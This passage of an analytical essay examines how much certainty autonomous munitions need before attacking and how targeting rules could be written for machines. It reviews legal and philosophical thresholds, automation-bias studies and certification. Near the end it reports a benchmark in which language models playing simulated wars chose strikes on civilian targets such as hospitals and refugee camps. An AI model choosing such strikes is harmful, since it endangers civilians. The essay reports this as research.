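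VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH.

They then break down the two probabilities: PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD, and PUH = PTM × PKD.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VDE | Value of the effect the attacker wants, such as slowing an enemy advance |
| PDE | Probability of achieving that effect |
| PTI | Probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly |
| PKD | Probability that the attack kills or damages what it is aimed at |
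| NKD | How closely the death or damage is linked to the desired effect |
| VUH | Value placed on the harm to civilians if the target is misidentified |
| PUH | Probability of that harm |
| PTM | Probability that the supposed target is really a protected person or object |

Their example is an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of him walking in gives a higher PTI than an informant's tip from several days ago. PKD depends on which floor he is on and whether the walls are wood or concrete. NKD depends on whether his group would soon find another capable leader. If the attacker only wants to disrupt the group's command during a short operation, NKD can be high even if a successor is waiting.

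If PKD is the same for military and civilian targets and NKD is 1, the framework reduces to the simple formula. The extra terms tend to raise the threshold. When C is nine times B, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.90. The threshold rises to 0.95 if destroying an armoured vehicle achieves only half the hoped-for effect. If destroying the vehicle achieves the full effect, but the munition destroys 60 per cent of the armoured vehicles it strikes and 95 per cent of the buses, which have no armour, the threshold is 0.93.

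Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold of certainty. They say it doesn't match how forces choose targets and doesn't balance military necessity against humanity, which they think all targeting rules must do. Proportionality already works on a sliding scale, since great civilian harm may be lawful when the military advantage is very high, and slight harm may be unlawful when the advantage is low. They cite ICRC guidance from 2009 that makes the required certainty depend on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. They also dislike the word "positive" in the American term "positive identification" because it suggests a fixed level of certainty.

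Their argument is about the law, so a force can still adopt a fixed threshold as policy. The 2013 American policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields did roughly that, requiring "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt.

The law professor Geoffrey Corn prefers steps to a sliding scale. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his proposal, reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment, probable cause would be needed for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. The steps are easier to teach than a formula, but they don't help with the vehicle under the trees. An attacker who can't tell whether it is an armoured personnel carrier or a bus doesn't know whether to apply reasonable suspicion or probable cause.

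Schmitt and Schauss hold that even after an identification passes the test, an attacker must use any feasible means of resolving doubt that is more than speculative. For the munition at 0.92, the attacker would then be legally required to take the second look if it is feasible.

### Could a machine use the framework?

Schmitt and Schauss warn that treating their formulas as mechanical calculations "would badly distort our intent". They offer the symbols only to help commanders organise their thinking, and they leave the judgement to a reasonable commander. They also think the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically, which is a problem for software because it needs numbers.

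Tests can estimate PKD, and a calibrated score, corrected for the base rate, can serve as PTI. But NKD and the two values depend on the wider battle, most of which a camera over farmland cannot detect. An attack that cuts enemy communications is worth less if the enemy has a back-up system, and an attack on troops fleeing in disarray is usually worth less than one on troops who are fighting.

People could still work through the comparison before launch and give the munition only the resulting threshold, but that threshold can go out of date. If the enemy starts to retreat an hour after launch, destroying one more armoured vehicle becomes less valuable, so the threshold should rise. Nobody can raise it if the radio link is jammed. The commander could allow for this by basing the threshold on the lowest military value a target is likely to have during the flight.

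A commander who wants to attack can also inflate VDE until the threshold is low enough. The same can happen when a person makes each decision, but a threshold set before launch leaves a written record, which a reviewer can compare with what the commander knew at the time.

### A minimum that no gain can buy off

A more serious problem with the balancing method is that it can justify attacking a vehicle that is 90 per cent likely to be a bus. If the target is valuable enough that B is nine times C, the threshold falls to 0.10. Schmitt and Schauss exclude attacks based on mere speculation, but that would not rule out this attack if solid evidence supported the 10 per cent probability.

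Adil Haque's *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) made this objection before the formulas were published. It argues that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally, and so would sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

Haque's alternative begins with a minimum standard that applies whatever the stakes. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, Haque's 2017 book sets two conditions for a reasonable belief. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected. It must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming any belief instead of suspending judgement.

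The condition about weight covers cases that a probability alone does not. It would probably rule out the munition with the broken camera, whose 95 per cent probability is based entirely on the sector and not on the vehicle. It also matters for classifiers that must choose from a fixed list, because they can give an object a high score without any real basis.

Above the minimum, the required certainty rises with the cost of a mistaken attack relative to the cost of wrongly holding back. Haque illustrates this with three armed men:

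- If they pose no immediate threat, a soldier may attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents.
- If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, he needs to be reasonably confident of it.
- If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough.

The required certainty rises more steeply than it would under balancing, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. For planned killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque requires, with rare exceptions, conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. Soldiers must also accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. A munition has no crew, so flying it lower for a better look usually risks only the munition.

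Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports philosophy into the law. But the treaty's doubt rule requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it is hard to see how an attacker could do that while attacking someone who is probably a civilian. A minimum level of certainty therefore has some legal support apart from Haque's moral argument.

### Where to put the minimum

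The "reasonable belief" standard does not set a numerical threshold for certainty. *Deontological Distinction in War* (Ferzan, 2019), a reply to Haque, replaces it with preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil courts, which a claim meets if it is more likely true than not. Ferzan argues that relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. Her standard is therefore easier to apply to a weapon, because nobody has to decide whether software believes anything. She also argues that it balances the right considerations while setting aside how many people are on each side.

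Ferzan also thinks Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he uses it again above the minimum. Even if this isn't double-counting, she would give the difference little weight, because soldiers have special duties to one another. These duties make failing to protect a comrade worse than failing to protect a stranger, which narrows the gap between letting die and killing.

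In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, which is not about war, the philosopher Christian Tarsney arrives at 0.5 by another route. He starts from the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. If a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise is acceptable, it seems odd to strictly forbid a 28 per cent chance.

He imagines someone who would like to go to a match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a real promise, going to the match when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the promise was made, painting is at least as likely as the match to turn out at least as well as any given outcome on this list, and for some outcomes it is more likely. Decision theorists say that painting *stochastically dominates* the match, and there is no good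 reason to choose a dominated option. If the chance is 49 per cent, the match has a 51 per cent chance of turning out at least second best, against 49 per cent for painting, so neither option dominates.

By the same reasoning, an attacker must think it more likely than not that an attack violates no one's rights. But Tarsney accepts that this is only a minimum. The argument sets the same threshold for white lies as for killing, and he does not think a judge can stop worrying that a defendant is innocent just because the chance is 49 per cent rather than 51.

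The same worry applies to Ferzan's standard if it is the only test. A munition that made every attack at a calibrated probability of 0.51 would hit 49 civilian objects for every 51 lawful targets. So 0.5 is a plausible minimum even when stopping an attack is urgent, but it is far too low as a standing order for searching for vehicles to attack.

### Weighing rights instead of setting a threshold

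Seth Lazar would give up fixed thresholds of certainty. His paper *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) concludes that a standard for killing modelled on proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces "insurmountable obstacles". He finds it more promising to include rights in decision theory. The attacker still multiplies values by probabilities, but the values reflect rights as well as the number of deaths.

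In the example of the launcher and the ambulance, counting deaths alone favoured a strike at random when the launcher would kill 20 people. If killing an innocent person is instead counted as k times as bad as letting one die, a strike at even odds has an expected harm of 3k + 10, compared with 20 for holding fire, so holding fire is better when k is greater than about 3.3. Giving killing more weight restrains uncertain strikes as a threshold would, but without a sudden jump from permitted to forbidden.

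But a large enough gain will always outweigh the right. If the launcher would kill 200 people, holding fire is better only if k is greater than about 33. Tarsney thinks this approach loses most of what distinguishes rights-based ethics from adding up consequences.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that an act with a different risk is a different act. In his example, a farmer wants to save time by driving a high truck across fields where children often play and where he could not see them. He may not do this to sell his wheat, but he plausibly must if the truck carries food to a famine and the children are strictly banned from the fields during the harvest. Tenenbaum rejects explaining these verdicts by multiplying the risk to the children by some value.

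His view usually needs no numerical probabilities, so it gives software little to compute with. It may be more useful to the people who launch the weapon. Before anyone calculates a threshold, a commander can see that sending a munition over an empty training ground is a different act from sending it into a town full of buses.

### Does risk make a wrongful killing worse?

An attacker's certainty may matter even after everyone knows what the target was. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, workers had checked the building, and the chance that anyone was there was 0.01. In another, Allie heard a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 0.8. Most people would say that she is more to blame in the second version but that the killing itself is equally wrong in both.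 Lazar thinks the second killing is worse in itself, because the risk she was prepared to take is one of the relevant facts.

One of Lazar's arguments concerns respect. It uses the threshold formula in reverse, to work out from the risk Allie accepts how much she values avoiding an innocent death. If she goes ahead with the demolition at a 0.8 risk of killing an innocent person, she values avoiding that death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. At a risk of 0.01, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. His other argument concerns security. People are secure only if their safety does not depend on luck, and by going ahead at 0.8, Allie shows that she would also go ahead at any lower risk. Lazar extends the claim to cases where the doubt is about whether the victim has lost the right not to be killed.

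When a force sets a munition's identification threshold, it specifies how much risk of attacking civilians it will accept. A force that sets the threshold at 0.60 is prepared to attack any vehicle with up to a 40 per cent chance of being civilian, so the safety of people travelling by bus depends partly on luck.

If Lazar is right, C grows as the threshold falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of a killing increases linearly with the risk, so that a killing at a 40 per cent risk is 1.4 times as bad as one at almost no risk. A threshold of 0.50 would then rise to about 0.59, but one of 0.90 would rise only to 0.91. The adjustment therefore matters mainly for attackers who accept a lot of doubt.

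Lazar judges an attack by the probability the agent sincerely holds. A commander who trusted the US Air Force's overconfident program would therefore commit a lesser wrong than one who knew its real accuracy and attacked anyway. That seems right about the commanders, but it means the military needs a separate duty to test the program.

### A thousand attacks

All of these thresholds apply to one attack at a time. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 attacks, each on a target with a well-calibrated 0.95 probability of being lawful. Every attack passes a threshold of 0.90, but the force should expect about 50 of them to hit something civilian. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64, and at least one error is more likely than not after 14 attacks.

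Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in 2006, against moral theories that absolutely forbid killing the innocent. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Such a theory allows shooting a skier who means to kill, but never one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of shooting an unaware skier is 6 per cent, and the risk for each skier is 5 per cent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers carries a risk of nearly 10 per cent, which is over the limit.

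In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows that an absolute rule is hard to apply when it is uncertain whether an act would break it. If the rule forbids any risk of breaking it, it forbids almost everything. If it forbids only acts that are certain to break it, it almost never applies. If it sets a threshold between the two, it can permit each of several acts individually but forbid them together. Huemer gives the example of criminal courts, which will convict some innocent people over the years unless they demand absolute certainty, as everyone who runs them knows.

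The threshold formula avoids this contradiction because it adds up harms and benefits. If C is nineteen times B, one attack at 0.95 breaks even, and so do 1,000 of them, because the 950 expected hits gain B each and the 50 expected mistakes lose 19B each. Huemer recommends a solution of this kind, in which every moral reason has a finite weight, which is multiplied by the probability that the reason applies. People who want an absolute minimum like Haque's can't accept this solution and need another way to answer the contradiction.

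Tarsney replies that moral theories of this type judge each choice separately, so the total risk raises no further question. He admits a drawback. If the skiers can be stopped only by a single bullet that kills both, the shooter has just one choice, and it is forbidden because its risk is above the limit. The same shot would have been allowed if the shooter had also been able to shoot them one at a time. A commander who launches a fleet of autonomous munitions is in much the same position as the shooter with one bullet, because he decides once and has no separate choice about each of the 1,000 attacks. Tarsney's reply is therefore weakest for autonomous weapons, even if it works for a soldier who decides 1,000 times.

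Another reply is that the commander intends to hit only armoured vehicles. Huemer answers with the example of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, then says that he never needed his victims to be innocent. This does not excuse the pilot, because he deliberately harmed people he had good reason to believe were innocent. A munition's strike on the vehicle in view is also deliberate, so somebody still has to decide what probability of the vehicle being civilian is acceptable.

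### Limits on risk per person and on a campaign

One could limit the risk to each individual instead of the total. Courts seem acceptable partly because any particular innocent person is very unlikely to end up in prison. But Huemer shows that this limit can't work alone. Suppose no one may face more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million people, and bombing it to destruction. Each inhabitant faces a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids the shooting and allows the bombing.

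The same flaw affects a search for armoured vehicles. If a fleet hits 20 buses, the risk to each bus is 10 per cent in a town with 200 buses and 1 per cent in a city with 2,000. The number of deaths is the same, but a limit on the risk to each person is easier to meet in the city.

A limit on the whole campaign would restrict the total risk directly. Huemer considers a limit on the risk from sequences of acts and raises three objections. Any large system will exceed the limit, however careful each decision is. It is unclear whose acts should count toward it. And in criminal trials, the standard of proof for one defendant would depend on how much of the permitted risk earlier verdicts had used up.

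These objections are weaker in war. The first rules out a limit on the chance of *any* wrongful attack, because that chance approaches certainty as attacks multiply, but a force can limit the expected *number* instead. For example, a limit of five expected wrongful attacks in a campaign would permit 100 attacks at 0.95 certainty, or 1,000 at 0.995. The limit should count the acts of the whole force, or commanders could get around it by dividing the fleet among themselves. The third objection is strong in court because defendants can fairly demand equal treatment, but nobody has a right to have a munition attack today on the evidence that was enough yesterday. However, stopping early leaves people in danger from the remaining enemy vehicles.

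Small risks to bystanders add up in the same way. Most experts on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, thought that incidental harm should count in full if it is expected and not at all if it is speculative. Schmitt and Schauss agree with the minority, who would weight harm by its probability. Their view suits a fleet better, because if commanders could dismiss a 5 per cent chance of killing a passer-by as speculative, they could do so 1,000 times, and about 50 people would die.

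To apply a campaign limit, a force can add up the probability that each target is unlawful, counting 0.05 for an attack made at 0.95 certainty, and stop when the total reaches the limit. This works only if the probabilities are right. If the munitions report 0.95 but only 80 per cent of their targets are lawful, the total after 1,000 attacks will be 50, but the munitions will have hit about 200 civilian objects. The force therefore has to inspect at least a sample of the wrecks during the campaign.

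## How can a rule for doubtful cases be written so that a machine can follow it?

Besides a certainty threshold, a munition's rules must specify what counts as a target, where and when the munition may search, and what it should do when it can't identify what it has found. Several kinds of rule address these points, and a force would probably combine them. They differ mainly in what the weapon has to recognise for the rule to work.

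### A narrow target profile

The simplest approach is to limit what can trigger an attack. Article 36 illustrates this with landmines. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a child or a goat can set it off. Almost no one on foot can set off an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms, but a farmer on a tractor still can.

A munition with a narrow target profile has to recognise its targets but doesn't have to recognise buses. The brigade could narrow the profile from "large warm vehicle" to "tracked vehicle with a turret and a long gun", which few buses would match. But the munition would then ignore wheeled personnel carriers and miss a tank whose gun was behind a tree. A narrow profile also doesn't settle legal status, since an old tank displayed as a war memorial outside a town hall would match it.

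Commanders also have to know what else fits the profile. Article 36 gives the example of a sensor that detects hot engines. It would be wrong to test that sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. If the software learned its profile from images, even careful testers may struggle to find the other objects that fit it, because the objects that cause false alarms may look nothing like a tank to a person.

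### A confidence threshold with restraint as the default

Another rule is "attack only if the score is above 0.95, and otherwise do nothing". The second half covers situations nobody listed, such as a fogged lens, an unfamiliar vehicle or two sensors that disagree. The opposite default, "attack any large vehicle in the area unless it is recognisably civilian", would make every unfamiliar large vehicle there a target, which is hard to reconcile with the doubt rule.

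This form requires the weapon to detect when its identification is uncertain, and image software is often bad at that. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a network that recognised a simulated school bus in its normal position but misidentified it in unusual ones. As Cummings notes, a bus on its side is rare in everyday driving, but such sights are typical of a battlefield. If the network gives the wrong label a high confidence score, the default doesn't apply and the weapon attacks.

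Holding fire can also endanger the people a weapon protects. Cummings points out that even an attentive person takes about half a second to react, so forces let machines fire at incoming rockets. A defensive gun that held fire whenever identification was uncertain might let a rocket through. If the munition over the farmland holds fire, the only loss is usually a missed target, which another munition may find later.

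### A veto for protected people and objects

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose "minimally-just" AI. The weapon would hold fire when it recognised certain protected things, such as a red cross, but would not judge whether an attack was right overall.

Article 36 sums up this form of rule as "Target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". The veto in the "unless" clause requires the weapon to recognise more than a narrow target profile does, because civilians and their property vary so widely. Many wartime ambulances, for example, are ordinary vans. A veto based on a list doesn't protect anything missing from that list.

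Article 36 objects mainly that the veto reverses the presumption of civilian status, because a weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected leaves civilians to identify themselves. The veto could also undermine the red cross emblem by giving the enemy another reason to misuse it.

The point about the presumption is very strong if the veto is the only safeguard. It is weaker if the weapon also has a demanding target profile, because a vehicle must then qualify as a target before the veto matters, and lacking a red cross does not help it qualify. Adding a veto can only prevent attacks on a single flight, but commanders who trust it may launch more flights. If the veto stops half of the mistaken strikes and commanders launch three times as many flights, mistaken strikes rise by half.

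Article 36 therefore suggests that commanders estimate civilian harm as if there were no veto. It is less worried about vetoes in controlled settings, such as a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

### A separate check on each proposed attack

The roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor" in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the mechanism that carries it out. It checks each proposal against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law and the rules of engagement, and blocks any that breaks one. The weapon also needs a positive instruction to use force, so it may not attack something merely because no rule forbids it.

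A governor could block a strike on a tank next to a hospital that is on its map, or a strike outside the permitted hours. But it can apply its prohibitions only to facts described in the terms they use. If the classifier reports a bus as "armoured vehicle, 0.97", the governor correctly applies the rules for armoured vehicles and allows a strike on the bus.

The governor's main advantage is that people can inspect it. A commander can read the list of prohibitions and add one for a new mission, which is much harder to do with a network trained on images. If the governor also records which rule blocked each proposal, reviewers can count how often the rest of the system proposes prohibited attacks.

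### Limits on place, time and number of attacks

Limits on place, time and number are the easiest for a machine to follow, even though jamming can make its position reading wrong. The weapon only has to track its own position, the time and how many attacks it has made, without recognising anything on the ground.

The measures that Trumbull proposes in the Lieber Institute article (night flights, a distance of 500 feet from schools and, in built-up areas, a smaller warhead) show what such limits can do. Take the town from the earlier example, with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 buses, and suppose that 180 of the buses park at schools overnight but only 20 are there at any moment during the day. With Trumbull's error rates, the averages are:

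| Conditions | Buses the munition examines | Buses it marks | Armoured vehicles it marks | Buses as a share of marked objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no limit on place | 200 | 20 | 9.9 | 67% |
| Day, away from schools | 180 | 18 | 9.9 | 65% |
| Night, no limit on place | 200 | 20 | 9.9 | 67% |
| Night, away from schools | 20 | 2 | 9.9 | 17% |

Neither measure alone does much to reduce the number of buses the munition marks. The school limit works at night because the buses then gather in places the operator can mark on a map. The table's figures do not reflect the other benefits, which are empty buses at night and a smaller blast around real targets.

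The limits change which buses the munition examines but don't change how it classifies them, so the protection depends on how well the operator knows the town. If the buses spend the night at a depot that isn't on the map, the limit around schools won't protect them. The operator also can't assume that an error rate measured by day holds at night.

A rule that protects an area has to forbid strikes inside it as well as flight. Trumbull's operator programs the munition not to fly within 500 feet of a school, but its camera can see much farther, so it could spot a parked bus inside the boundary from outside and attack. An enemy who learns of such a rule may park armoured vehicles in schoolyards, and the brigade will then have to find another way to deal with those vehicles.

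Time limits work because a commander's information goes out of date. Article 36 argues that the longer and more widely a weapon searches, the less its user knows about what it will encounter. The limit can apply only to the part of the flight when the weapon is searching for targets. For example, a munition might cross a village with its targeting software off and begin to search only when it reaches the fields beyond.

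Limiting the number of attacks restricts the damage from an unanticipated error. Article 36 holds that a weapon should not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal decision. A brigade with fifty identical munitions could apply this by launching five and inspecting what they hit before launching the rest. If all fifty share a flaw, the brigade may discover it after a few bad strikes.

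Forces can also try to keep civilians out of the area. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, some landmines are lawful only inside a fenced perimeter that soldiers monitor. But fences fall down and guards flee, and the advocacy group Article 36 warns that such rules can make civilians responsible for staying away. Keeping civilians out would be hard in an area of farmland and villages.

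### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A rule might require the munition to refer any object that scores between 0.60 and 0.95 to an operator. Like the default of restraint, this works only if the score reflects the uncertainty. A bus mistakenly scored at 0.97 would not be referred, so the rule does not catch the errors with the highest scores.

How much the operator adds depends partly on the information he has. If he receives only the munition's blurred image with the label "armoured vehicle, 0.71", he has no more evidence than the software had. He can add more if he also has a map of bus routes, a report from a scout or control of a second camera.

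The operator also needs time. Cummings describes how time pressure and stress lead soldiers and pilots to overlook relevant information, even when they are responsible for the final decision. She does not think putting an operator in this position amounts to meaningful human control.

Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of suspected fighters, became the best-known example of hurried review. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think these reports were probably wrong. They write that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, giving each operator more time would not have changed the most important decision, which was what level of confidence to accept.

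Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's answer too readily, which researchers call automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied it with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 participants watched a quick series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol one of the images had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them beforehand that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answers at random.

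When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, not much better than guessing. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs, with an average confidence of 49 out of 100 against 66. This suggests that referral may work poorly, because a munition that refers only doubtful cases sends its operator the images he is likely to be unsure about.

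The experiment tested memory, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model how armed forces identify targets. The participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how trained drone operators would respond.

Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to that group, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

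The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. (The paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text and 14 and 23 per cent in its tables, but the ratios are similar.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they considered how much trust it deserved.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since the advice was sometimes right.

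Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the task and the incentives. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger when paid online participants judged matters in which they had no stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can approve a strike with one button but has to write a justification to reject it, he will probably approve more strikes than he should.

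People can also distrust machines too much. Participants in the military field study *Robots in the moral loop* often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. Distrust can be deadly when the machine is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

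One way to reduce both problems is to have the operator identify the vehicle before he sees the machine's answer, and to allow an attack only if both identify it as a target. This keeps the machine's answer from leading the operator to approve a strike he would have rejected, and keeps him from attacking a vehicle the machine has correctly recognised as a bus. However, more real targets will go unattacked under this rule.

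Referral to an operator also becomes a weaker safeguard as the weapon becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has agreed with a munition 200 times in a row may hardly look at the next image.

CNA, an American research organisation that studied military operations in Afghanistan, recommends using more human judgement when planning attacks (CNA, 2018). For instance, forces there used surveillance before an operation to learn what normal civilian activity in the area looked like. CNA found that such changes reduced civilian casualties without apparently making the missions less effective.

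Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, make a similar case based on mission command, in which a commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the limits, and leaves subordinates to work out the details. But a good lieutenant also knows why he has an order and can depart from it when it no longer serves its purpose. Because the munition can't do this, a commander has to give it much tighter limits than he would give a lieutenant.

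### Certifying the weapon by testing

Cummings prefers "meaningful human certification" to a requirement for human control at the moment of attack. She separates decisions into two layers, strategic and design. In the strategic layer, people decide what is a lawful target and under what conditions a force may attack it. In the design layer, tests must establish whether the weapon can identify that target, respond to unexpected events and respect the rules of engagement better than people could in similar circumstances.

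The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows why she wants strict standards for both. An American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the coordinates it had received, but faulty maps and a poor review had put the target in the wrong place, a mistake that no test of the bomb would have revealed. The bomb killed three journalists about 500 yards from the intended target, a supply warehouse.

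Cummings thinks weapons can already meet the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. Her example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which compares the ground below with stored images. But she would bar autonomous weapons from attacking moving or unexpected targets until the weapons prove significantly better than people at identifying them. Under her proposal, the munition over the farmland would not be certified to attack the vehicle under the trees.

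Image recognition has improved a lot since Cummings wrote in 2019, but Shaya's more recent radar tests show how badly it can still fail in new surroundings. A certificate would therefore have to state which terrain, weather and traffic the tests covered, and it should lapse when the software changes. Cummings says that engineers do not yet know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something. This makes certification hard, but it is also a good reason to require it before approving the weapon.

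She also wants to end American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That protection gives them less reason to look for the conditions in which their products fail.

### Can a machine follow a rule in ordinary language?

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) gives three reasons why it is harder than it seems for a force to avoid all these separate rules by giving the machine the law itself.

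Laws differ greatly in kind. A computer command links a specific condition to a specific action, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. The laws of war range between these extremes, and some permit actions while others forbid them.

The second problem is vague language. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. What this rule requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable", which varies between communities.

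The third is that rules affect one another, so someone who knows only one of the relevant rules can't work out what to do. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and the US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on assassination, though the clause doesn't use that word. Schieman also describes a conflict in counter-insurgency wars between the Geneva Conventions, which protect marked medical vehicles, and rules of engagement, which have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be collecting the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons.

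These objections are strongest against a machine that has to interpret the law. They matter less for a munition that follows a list of areas, hours and scores, because people have already interpreted the law before launch. The difficulty then is for those people to foresee the situations the munition will meet.

Schieman considers the reply that a weapon doesn't need to *follow* the law as long as its behaviour complies with it. He has some sympathy for this but worries about accidental compliance. He gives the example of wearing shoes at his computer, which complies with an imaginary rule requiring them, though the rule has no influence on what he does. Similarly, a network trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn something close to "never target civilians" without learning the rule itself, and nobody would notice the difference until an unusual case came up.

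A munition may spare a bus because it follows an explicit rule or because its learned behaviour complies with one. The outcome for the passengers is the same, but the difference affects how well people can predict the next case. A reviewer can read an explicit ban on strikes near schools, but if a network has learned to avoid such strikes, the reviewer can only test its behaviour on a sample of cases.

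Obeying every rule may not prevent harm. CNA mentions a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. They followed traffic rules but did not anticipate other people's bad driving.

### What language models chose

Large language models can discuss what "reasonable" means, so they may seem to solve the problem of vague wording. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested the choices that GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 made in simulated wars. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

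In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns after one of them had invaded another. On every turn, each country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, divided equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

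| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Civilian strikes became more common as the wars went on. Across all the models, at least one country chose such a strike in 2.5 per cent of the first four turns and 25.3 per cent of the last five. For LLaMA-3.1, the figure for the last five turns was 47.3 per cent. The region made little difference to how often these strikes occurred.

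The models rarely chose civilian targets. Six countries with three actions each per turn can take 252 actions over 14 turns, and even LLaMA-3.1 used only about 1.4 per cent of these on civilian targets. But attacking 70 lawful targets first does not make a hospital a lawful one. Many of the dual-use strikes, however, could be lawful.

The benchmark's instructions contained no rules of war, so its results don't show that the models failed to follow the law. The prompts told the models only to treat their decisions as having real consequences for people and infrastructure. Drinkall also acknowledges that a list in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The targets were not in doubt either, because the options had names such as "Civilian Hospital".

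The results show that a force can't rely on a general-purpose model to supply restraint that its instructions leave out. Testing whether a model can *follow* rules of engagement would require giving it the rules, making some of the targets ambiguous and counting its mistakes.

### A sample rule

A rule for the munition over the farmland could combine several of these forms:

> A munition may attack a vehicle only if the vehicle is inside the approved area during the approved hours, two different kinds of sensor each identify it as a listed type of armoured vehicle with the required certainty, and neither sensor detects a listed sign of protected people or objects nearby. If any condition fails or cannot be checked, the munition must not attack. An operator may forbid an attack but may not waive a condition. After three strikes by munitions of this model, all munitions of that model must stop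 attacking until a person has reviewed what they hit.

The commander would have to replace "approved", "listed", "required" and "nearby" with definite values before launch.

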